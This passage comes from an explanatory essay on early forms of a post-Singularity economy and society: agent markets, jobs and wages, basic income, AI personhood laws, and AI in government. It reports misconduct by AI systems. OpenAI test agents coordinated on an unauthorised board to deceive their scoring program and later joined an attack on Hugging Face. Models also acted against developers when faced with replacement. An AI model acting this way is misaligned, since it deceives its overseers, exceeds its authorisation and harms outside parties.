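These shops are early forms of automated management. Software makes some of the decisions that a manager would otherwise make, as it would in a machine-run firm, but the shops still need human labour to grow. A business that sold only digital goods would have a better chance of becoming a firm without staff.

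### How agents find, bargain and pay

A machine economy also needs machines to trade with one another. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist partly because using markets involves transaction costs. Much of that cost is human time. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could search and bargain very cheaply, which would change what firms do themselves and what they buy.

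Someone who needs a kitchen sink repaired might stop after two phone calls, because each further call takes more time than it is likely to save. An AI agent could work out the likely fault from photographs, ask thirty plumbers for a quote, negotiate with the best three and book one. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in markets where people already hire intermediaries or use matching sites, such as housing and recruitment.

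How well this works depends on what the agent has to know about its client. A person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about schools, noise, the journey to work and dozens of other things, and may struggle to list them all. An agent also has to judge when to stop and ask the client. Easy searching can also cause problems, for instance if every agent contacts every plumber and the plumbers can't answer them all.

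When an AI agent pays for something, the merchant needs to know that it has permission to spend the money. The simplest solution is to give the agent a card with a spending limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, instead has the customer sign a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy, which the merchant and the bank can check. Other shared standards let agents exchange messages or use outside software.

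*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes trades between AI assistants that people would hardly bother to make themselves. Two assistants might try to book the same holiday flat for their users. The one that gives way could receive a small payment in a special agent currency and spend it later on a request that matters more to its user. Such detailed bargaining may be worthwhile for assistants because it takes them a fraction of a second.

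The paper calls such a system a "sandbox economy" and discusses how permeable its boundary is, or how easily events on one side affect the other. It expects a very permeable agent economy to arise unless people plan otherwise. The danger is something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading appears to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices. A separate currency for agents could partly insulate people from a crash among them, but no single company can create this separation, because others could keep trading across the boundary.

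Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this kind that the company tested in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, and each person's agent received $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

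The experimenters ran the market four times, and in two of the runs they randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was.

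Participants barely noticed the difference between the models and rated their deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger in the other, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Random assignment makes the evidence for the price gap fairly convincing, but the traders were colleagues with little at stake, and nobody had built an agent to exploit the others.

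Evidence from large commercial markets is much thinner. On Douyin, the Chinese video and shopping platform, about 5 per cent of purchases in October 2026 came through chatbot links, and more than 20 per cent for products such as supplements. The Straits Times' *China's Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test* takes these figures from WPIC, a marketing and research firm. Software therefore guides a noticeable share of shopping on one platform, but a person who taps a link still decides whether to buy, so the figures don't measure trade between agents. It is also unclear whether people buy more as a result, since total sales in the Singles Day festival had risen only 2.4 per cent by the end of October.

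Project Deal comes closer than any of the shops to an early form of a post-Singularity social structure. Its agents did part of a market's work in the way predicted, and doubling the number of deals would not have required more human bargaining, though employees still had to carry the goods to the office. But the deals were worth about half a month's rent for Luna's store in total, and the much larger trade on Douyin still depends on human buyers.

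### Teams that assemble for one job

If agents make markets cheaper to use, large firms might break up into temporary teams, as Chislenko predicted in 1998. A small example is the team that formed only to decorate Luna's store and then dispersed. Luna found the painters and contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone, paid them and left a review.

A human manager could have done the same in an afternoon, and the painters were people, who can't be copied. The arrangement does the right job, partly by the right means, but it fails on growth because redecorating two stores takes twice as many hours of painting as redecorating one.

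Teams made only of agents avoid that limit. Anthropic's experiment with nine research agents, which Clark described, is a better candidate because one person set the initial directions and the agents did the research. Twice as many agents would not necessarily have needed twice as many directions from a person. They might have needed twice as much checking, depending on how far people could trust the results, and one experiment inside an AI company is not enough to show how much checking other firms would need.

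Easier coordination may not make organisations temporary, either. The same agents that help a firm buy services from outside can also help it manage more work inside. If finding a designer takes a minute instead of a week, the firm has less reason to employ one, but if supervising a hundred designers becomes just as easy, it also has less reason to stay small. By Coase's argument, firms should shrink only if the cost of using markets falls more than the cost of managing.

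Andon Labs organises its own businesses conventionally, with a lead agent as chief executive and other agents handling purchasing, logistics and customers. These are departments, although software could dissolve them almost instantly. So temporary teams of agents already pass the tests for some tasks inside a firm, but there is little sign that they are replacing the firm itself.

### What has happened to work

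An automated store's failure is weak evidence about the millions of firms that use AI for part of their work. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If it kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031.

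The Census series is useful because the question stayed the same and the sample includes small firms, which surveys by consultants often miss. But it counts the firms that use AI without measuring how much of their work AI does, so a bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated a whole department.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The answers came from managers, who may disagree about what counts as an agent or how much of a profit came from using one. But companies had more reason to exaggerate the benefit than to hide it, so the flat figure suggests that adoption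 is well ahead of results.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software, the field where AI is strongest. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If coding activity rose by the full 180 per cent, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3).

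People may still have to decide what to build, test it and make it usable, which would limit output. Or much of the new code may have little value. The comparison alone cannot separate these explanations, because it counts releases and downloads rather than hours of work. It also misses software that companies write for their own use and never publish. But it gives clear reason not to treat a rise in machine activity as a rise in production.

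Evidence on jobs is mixed, and the strongest sign of change is among young workers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to study workers who might show early signs of trouble. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

Payroll records are better evidence than surveys of what people expect, because they show who actually has a job, but it is hard to tell from them why employment changed. Jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, also had a hiring boom during the pandemic and suffered when interest rates rose. Comparing workers inside the same firm removes some of these influences, but not a change that affects only one occupation. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not show that production no longer depends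 on people, since a firm can stop hiring beginners because AI makes its experienced staff more useful.

Studies of workers of all ages suggest less disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched data on chatbot use in Denmark with official records and found only small effects on earnings and hours, despite rapid adoption. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews this study alongside others with conflicting results. Exposure to AI was associated with rising employment in Europe before chatbots became common, while adoption was associated with falling employment in American local labour markets. Ruan concludes that the effects depend on the task, the country's institutions and the period.

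Denmark is a small, rich country with strong worker protections, and the study covers only the first few years of chatbots. It could not show what happens once agents take over whole jobs. But it is good evidence that, in those years, wages had not begun to be replaced as most people's main source of income.

Over the past year, firms have reorganised some work, and young people may be worse off as a result. Very little of this passes the growth test. A company that uses AI to produce more with the same staff has moved closer to passing it, but McKinsey's and Demirer's figures show no sign that output in general can now grow without people.

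### What automation could do to wages

Current wages may be a poor guide to later ones, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as a range of tasks that machines take over in order, from simple to complex. In their model, wages depend on whether automation, which leaves fewer tasks for people, outpaces investment, which gives each remaining worker more machines to work with.

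If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be and automation proceeds slowly enough, some work always remains and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because too many people compete for the remaining tasks. Scarce land or minerals could make the fall worse by limiting economic growth.

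A simplified version shows how the race works. Every task receives an equal share of spending, and one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker. If a is the share of tasks that machines can do and k is the number of machines per worker, the wage is (k(1 − a)/a)^a, as long as this is above 1, the wage in an economy without machines. Below that point, workers earn more by competing with machines on the automated tasks, so the wage stays at 1.

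| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With ten machines per worker, raising automation from 50 to 80 per cent cuts wages by a third. If investment also raises the number of machines to a hundred per worker over the same period, wages quadruple. In both cases, once machines can do everything, a worker earns only what one machine would earn, however rich the economy has become.

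The small effects in Denmark are therefore hard to interpret, because they fit both a world in which AI never does more than help people and the early rows of the table. Rising wages could delay a new system of income, because voters would see little need for one until late in the process.

### Income that does not come from work

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. The state puts part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund, which invests it around the world. Almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year can claim the same amount. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, though more people worked part-time.

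The payment is small. The fund holds more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident. The law allows the state to draw about 5 per cent a year, which would come to some $5,500 each if all of it went to dividends, but much of it pays for public services. Since 2016 politicians have set the dividend each year, often below what the traditional formula would give. It was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, though by 2025 that bought less than a third as much.

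Cash trials have paid people more, for a limited time. The table gives three of the larger ones.

| Trial | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | €560 a month for two years to 2,000 unemployed people | Slightly more days in work, and better reported well-being |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes | Between one and two hours less work a week |
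| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22 a month, for up to 12 years, to adults in rural villages | No overall fall in work, but a shift from wage jobs to self-employment |

All three trials had comparison groups, so they give good evidence about how people respond to money. Most recipients did not stop working, which answers a common objection to a basic income. But the trials cannot show what happens when hardly anyone can find work, because recipients lived in economies where other people still earned wages, and the money came from taxpayers or donors outside the experiment.

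A 2025 American law comes a little closer to giving everyone a share in automated industry, though that was not its purpose. It gives $1,000 to each child born between 2025 and 2028, invested in funds that follow the American stock market, where AI companies have a large weight. If the investment grew by 7 per cent a year, it would be worth about $3,400 on the child's eighteenth birthday, which is a modest gift and nowhere near an income. The government pays for it mostly from taxes on people.

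The main weakness of any larger scheme is its reliance on those taxes. In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84 per cent of American federal revenue, and most of that came from wages. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal revenue. If wages collapsed, the government would lose most of its revenue just when people needed the payments.

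The government could tax the owners of the machines instead. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30 per cent and 40 is profit taxed at 20 per cent. The government collects 26, and workers keep 42. If automation turns all income into profit, the government needs 68 to maintain its services and replace workers' take-home pay. That requires a tax of 68 per cent if output has not changed, but only 34 per cent if output has doubled. A rich automated economy could afford the payments at a tax rate that many countries already impose on wages. Collecting the tax would be harder, because companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move. The owners would also have to accept the tax when, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, everyone else had lost much of their bargaining power.

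The cash trials and most welfare payments, like pensions funded from wages, fail the test of the same means. Alaska's dividend passes that test because it comes from property. It only partly passes the test of growth, because the companies the fund invests in still employ millions of people. As those companies automate, the dividend could become a fuller early form without any change in the law. The 2025 annual payment was still less than the average American employee earns in a week.

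## How far AI systems have become members of society or part of government

Luna, the AI store manager in San Francisco, could not sign the store's lease or legally employ its staff, because American law does not treat an AI agent as someone who can owe rent or wages. Minds that can be copied could hardly live alongside people as members of society unless they could own things, make binding promises and be held liable for harm. Replacing government officials with AI requires much less, because rulers can assign work to software that has no rights.

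### How a company can be a person

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties. Adults, babies and companies all qualify. When a bakery company borrows money, the company itself owes the debt. If it can't repay, the lender can take its ovens but usually not its shareholders' houses. The company needs an entry in a public register, property that others can claim, and people who act in its name, but it doesn't need to think or feel anything.

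The law can also grant some rights without the rest. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of companies, which can sign contracts and pay for harm they cause but cannot vote. A legislature could make an AI agent liable for damages without letting it marry or stand for office.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) acknowledges that penalties may not deter AI agents the way they deter companies. Penalties deter a company because the people who manage and own it fear losing money or going to prison. An AI agent might respond to the threat of losing money or computing power if its goals required them, but much more research is needed to establish whether it would.

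An AI agent might not need legal personhood to own property and sign contracts. About a decade ago, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American company law could allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. If courts accepted this, an agent could do both through the company.

### The states that have said no

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when the debate was mostly about rivers and animals. The law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but does not change the status of existing companies (*Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota followed in April 2023. Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, said in Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) that nobody could have anticipated how fast AI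 had expanded, and that human rights needed protection from it.

Utah passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2024, and Tennessee passed one in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the Tennessee law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person". The law firm Orrick says AI is also excluded from the state's definitions of "human being" and "life".

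Lawmakers have introduced such bills in twelve states, including the four that passed one. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Washington bill, written after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights, would deny legal personhood to AI, weather and astronomical objects. The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* would go further and declare by law that AI cannot have experiences. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, was certain of this because he believed that only humans bear God's image. Other sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

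These laws change little for now, since no AI system had legal rights before they passed. They mainly prevent judges from recognising such rights in a future case. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it takes a decision away from the courts.

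The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to consider new evidence. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so the Review goes too far in saying that the laws close the question permanently. But someone would have to campaign for repeal, and the AI systems concerned cannot vote. In the industrial revolution, factory inspectors and social insurance came decades after the machines, whereas lawmakers have passed these laws before there is anything to regulate. Even if AI systems gradually develop into something that could use legal standing, they may not receive it.

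### What limited standing could look like

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the law to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. They argue that an AI system that owns nothing has nothing to lose by breaking the law and nothing to gain from dealing honestly with people. Suppose an agent that owns its earnings has made $50,000 and then destroys a customer's records, at a cost of $20,000. A court can order the agent to pay for the loss, which gives it a reason to be careful next time.

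The same arrangement could also protect developers at their customers' expense. If the agent's account holds only $500, a customer who would otherwise have sued the developer gets $500, and the developer may pay nothing. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for drivers, or keep the developer liable for whatever the agent can't pay. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it could let manufacturers escape responsibility, and the Commission never proposed it.

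Copying makes legal standing harder to define for AI agents than for companies. If an agent borrows money and then runs as a thousand copies, the lender needs to know which of them owes the debt. The law could attach standing to one registered account and ignore the number of copies, just as it treats a company as one person however many people it employs. That might work for debts, but not for votes, which are meant to count individuals. AI Frontiers warns that a company could create very large numbers of digital voters. An agent that could own property might also build up wealth and political influence at people's expense, though a sufficiently powerful one might do so without legal status.

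### Precautions in case models have interests

Some protection for AI systems has come from a developer instead of a legislature. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in its chat app if a user kept making abusive or harmful requests after the model had tried to redirect them. The models are not supposed to use it when somebody may be about to hurt themselves or others. The user can start a new conversation immediately. Anthropic based the decision partly on tests in which Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks and showed a pattern of apparent distress when users pressed for them.

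In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expressed about later models, without promising to act on them. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter to write.

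The case for these measures is that they cost little and the stakes could be high. Storing a model's weights is very cheap compared with training it. Anthropic calls the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain", and a survey of 582 AI researchers, cited by The Regulatory Review, found a median estimate of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years. Anthropic also cited safety, because in some test scenarios models had acted against their developers' wishes when faced with replacement, and they might do so less if retirement did not mean deletion.

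One objection to them is that what a model says is weak evidence that it has experiences. A model learns from human writing, which is full of people who dislike abuse and fear death, so it could say the same things whether or not it experiences anything. According to The Regulatory Review, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers found emotion-like representations inside a model that influence what it does, but cautioned that these do not show whether it feels anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that treating models this way encourages people to believe they are conscious and to demand rights for them. Critics also suspect that companies talk about consciousness to distract from calls for oversight.

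The uncertainty seems to justify precautions that require few resources, at least where they don't take protection away from people. But these precautions do not make a model a member of society. No court can force Anthropic to keep its promise to a model, and the company can change its policy at any time. Even a legal duty to a model would not necessarily make it a member, since the law protects dogs from cruelty without letting them own anything or sign a lease.

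### A social network for agents

AI agents could also begin by forming a society among themselves. Moltbook, a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion around crustaceans, announced that humanity was obsolete and begun to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". By the time of *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site claimed on its homepage to have more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

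The number of agents was a poor measure of the number of independent participants. Security researchers found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of about 88 each. People could also post directly under an agent's name.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate what agents did on their own from what their owners told them to do. Most agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person could tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by their average. A result below 0.5 means fairly regular posting, and one above 1 means very irregular posting.

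| Timing of posts | Share of agents | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | 15.3% | Probably autonomous |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1) | 29.9% | Unclear |
| Irregular (above 1) | 54.8% | Probably influenced by people |

The site's 44-hour closure after the security breach provided a partial check, because a person had to log each agent back in when it reopened. Agents with irregular timing returned first, as one would expect if their owners were watching closely. Li also traced six of the stories that had attracted attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

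The method covers only 9,838 agents with at least five posts, fewer than one in five of those in the data. It can also misclassify agents, because an owner can schedule posts at regular times, and an agent that reacts to events may post irregularly without human help. Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence either, since owners wrote the files that set their agents' personalities. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the evidence that people were behind the most dramatic episodes is fairly strong.

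The agents that did seem autonomous formed few relationships. About 94 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned one another's comments far less often than people do on human networks. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments until the site intervened. A tenth of the posts received almost 97 per cent of the upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may only have looked like a human forum, or that social behaviour among agents may take a form unlike conversation.

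Three-quarters of the apparently autonomous agents on Moltbook disappeared from the later data. This may be partly because their owners never logged them back in, which would show how much the agents depended on people. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Moltbook therefore lasted as a business, but there is little sign that its agents built any organisation of their own.

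### A division of labour that nobody assigned

A group of agents with a common aim behaved very differently. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and much of their joint work was on ways to deceive the scoring program. About 700 later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

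Within hours, the agents began dividing the work. One agent became the main coordinator, giving hundreds of assignments and sorting them into several lines of research. It sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on the board at first, and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. METR followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents recruited others that had little time left, persuading them to run experiments that could ruin their own results but would inform the rest.

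The agents also developed rules for using shared resources. An "owner" controlled a file or a task, and others could post HOLD, STOP or VETO to prevent an action. In one case the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the file, because only the owner was supposed to do so. The teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other cases went worse, including one in which an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

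New customs spread by imitation. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and agents then began to sign important messages with a cryptographic key so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day, though not everyone checked the signatures.

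This is stronger evidence of organisation than anything on Moltbook. The agents had roles, precedents and a way to settle who was in charge of what, and no person had set these up for them. METR had to rely partly on AI systems to analyse the huge record, and warns that they were often unreliable, but it quotes many of the messages directly. The agents' shared aim probably explains much of the difference from Moltbook, since an agent with an impossible task had a reason to answer a useful message.

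METR studied only about four days of this activity. Many agents stopped when their runs ended on 12 July, including all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. The group also ran entirely on OpenAI's computers, so it could last only as long as the company was willing to run it. Yet a later set of agents found the board and adopted the written custom of signing messages after many of its first users were gone. Offices and courts outlive the people who work in them by passing on customs in this way. But this was only one handover, and nobody has shown that agents could sustain an organisation for months. The group resembled Chislenko's temporary organisations more than a new set of members in human society, because it had no recognised dealings with people and worked against their instructions.

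### Albania's minister on a screen

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella, which appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, had started as an assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. Rama said that public tenders would become completely free of corruption, and Diella told parliament that it had no relatives to favour.

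El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that Rama also said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. Diella's job was to process data quickly and give answers. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that Diella would not handle procurement alone. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella enabled a fraud, and suggested the programmer.

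Diella was given its title long before it had any power. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated announcement from the Albanian government's press office, the Media and Information Agency, still gave the use of AI in procurement as a target for the following autumn. On 7 October 2026, more than a year after Diella's appointment, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that it would begin that autumn. People could overrule Diella whenever they liked, and as far as these announcements show, it had not yet made any procurement decisions.

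Prosecutors placed the two heads of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest in a corruption case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. The allegations concern people, not the software. But whoever controls such a system can decide what data it receives and which tenders it handles, so they can use it to favor people they know even though the software has no personal ties.

### Who overrules the software

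Less famous systems have had more influence. Since 2007 Spanish police have used VioGén, a program that has no official title and uses fairly simple statistics, to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer more of it. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers could raise the level if they thought it too low, but studies of the system found that they left it unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases.

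Officers may rarely overrule the program because it is usually right or because they are busy and defer to it. One could tell the difference by giving officers cases with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct. Without such a test, the fact that officers can overrule the program is poor evidence that people are still making the decisions.

Governments have also begun to use AI to draft rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to draft new laws and suggest changes to old ones with AI, which the government expected to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. People still approve the laws, but how much they decide depends on whether they have time to read the drafts and how many they reject or substantially rewrite. The Emirates has large oil revenues and no powerful elected parliament, so few people outside the government could force it to reconsider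 a law.

From 2016, Australia's welfare agency replaced staff with an automated system for checking people's benefits against their yearly income. Staff had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and the system soon produced about 20,000 letters a week. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, which created false debts for people with irregular earnings. The courts took years to overrule the system, and a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

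The Australian program used ordinary arithmetic, so a state does not need advanced AI to issue decisions without officials. The number of decisions rose fiftyfold without fifty times as many staff, but much of the work had moved from paid officials to unpaid citizens. Recipients had to search for payslips from years before and spend hours on the telephone to prove that they owed nothing. The test of growth includes these hours as well as those of staff, so the scheme may not pass it.

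### Which features have an early form

The table applies the three tests for an early form to the features of both structures.

| Feature | Nearest arrangement in 2026 | Part of the job | Same cause | Growth without human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mind runs as many | Thousands of agents based on one model | Yes | Yes | Yes, where people need not check each copy |
| Minds merge | Engineers average the weights of two related models | No | Partly | Not tested |
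| AI systems hold rights and duties | Companies that own or employ things on an agent's behalf | Partly | No | No |
| Government without officials | Software that settles routine cases | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Government without taxpayers | Oil revenue | Yes | No | Partly |
| Government without soldiers | Drones and ground robots | Partly | Partly | No |

Copying is therefore an early form of one part of the first structure, but society treats the copies as tools. The copies also do not automatically share what they learn. The agents in OpenAI's test ran on a few models, yet they had to write to one another to share a discovery, much as human colleagues do.

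No early form of merging exists for AI systems. Averaging two models can combine some of their skills, but it does not join two lives, with their memories, promises and debts, into one. Under company law, when two companies merge, the new one normally takes over the contracts and debts of both. A legislature could apply similar rules to AI systems if they ever had contracts and debts of their own, which four American states do not allow.

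Routine government administration passes the first two tests and sometimes part of the third. It is the best early form of either structure, though it still relies on people to correct mistakes and handle unusual cases. Government revenue has changed much less, since rich countries still fund most of their spending by taxing people. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Ukrainian soldiers steered the machines remotely, so sending twice as many would have required more soldiers willing to operate them.

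## What would make a gradual transition stall, jump or become irreversible

A gradual transition depends on five conditions: intermediate AI systems are useful and reach buyers, they spread before newer ones overtake them, institutions have time to settle, no company or country gains a decisive lead, and steps can be undone. Depending on which condition fails, the transition can stop halfway, finish in a jump, or end in an arrangement that nobody can leave. The Ukrainian brigade that attacked with only drones and ground robots met the last condition because it still had trained infantry to send if its radio links failed, whereas a brigade that had relied on machines for ten years might have had nobody to send.

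### When a condition fails

Suppose a haulage company can buy lorries that drive themselves nearly all the time, but the law requires an alert driver in every cab. The company would save little on wages, so it would probably keep its old lorries, and the automation of haulage would stall. If engineers kept improving the technology on test tracks, a lorry that needed no driver might eventually go on sale. The stall would then end in a jump, because the company could dismiss all its drivers within a year or two. A laboratory can cause a similar jump by keeping useful systems to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

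Technology can also accumulate faster than it spreads, as Sandberg pointed out in 1998. One reason is that buyers may sensibly wait. If laboratories release a new AI model every four months, a hospital that needs two years to reorganise around one will see six newer models before it finishes. If each new model makes much of the work obsolete, the hospital may postpone reorganising. New firms have no old procedures to replace and would go ahead, so machine-run firms could develop in a few industries while most hospitals and ministries changed little. Those who wait sometimes catch up quickly, as in the many countries where most people got a mobile phone without ever having a landline.

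Institutions also need time to adapt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello to another tree. Their slowness is a bigger problem when society has to adapt more than once, because a second wave of change could arrive before it has finished adapting to the first.

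The first post-Singularity society could begin to emerge but never fully form, even while technology moves quickly. For example, automation might leave many people without jobs, and a country might begin to pay everyone an income. Voters might accept this because they see the recipients as people much like themselves. If wealthy families then used genetic engineering until humanity divided into groups that no longer mixed or had similar abilities, the better-off groups might stop paying for the others before anyone had come to take the income for granted.

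The order of the changes matters too, according to *Cyborg periods*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If AI learned to persuade people before it learned to do research, it could make some lines of research unpopular. It could also make some positions in a debate about a basic income unpopular. Early economic growth could instead help, because a government that became rich early would have the money for a basic income before most people needed it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers growth as one of AI's possible first large effects.

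A decisive lead would let one company or country choose the new structures for everyone else. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Faster progress would make a lead of the same length more dangerous. With a three-month lead, a developer's AI would be about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every four months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Three months is still too short to build chip factories or an army, so such a lead would be decisive only if software alone could stop the rivals, for instance by disabling their computers.

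### Why small steps are hard to undo

People lose skills that they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22 per cent afterwards. The fall took only months, although the study was observational, so other changes may explain part of it. An institution loses skills more completely when it stops hiring people to learn them.

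Competition also discourages going back, because a firm that returns to human labour pays more than its rivals. And a new arrangement makes money for some people, who can then defend it. American companies that sell tax software lobbied for years against a free official alternative. The tax authority introduced one in 2024 and withdrew it before the 2026 filing season. The lobbying may not have been the main reason for the withdrawal, but the companies could afford it only because so many people already paid for their software.

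These costs can trap an organisation. In an example with invented numbers, an office saves 10 a year by handing a task to software. Taking the task back costs 5 for each year since the change, because staff have left and other departments have adjusted. The office then discovers that the software does 12 a year in harm. Going back would end both the harm and the saving, a net gain of 2 a year, or 20 over the next ten years. If more than four years have passed since the change, taking the task back would cost more than that.

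| Years since the change | Cost of going back | Benefit over ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
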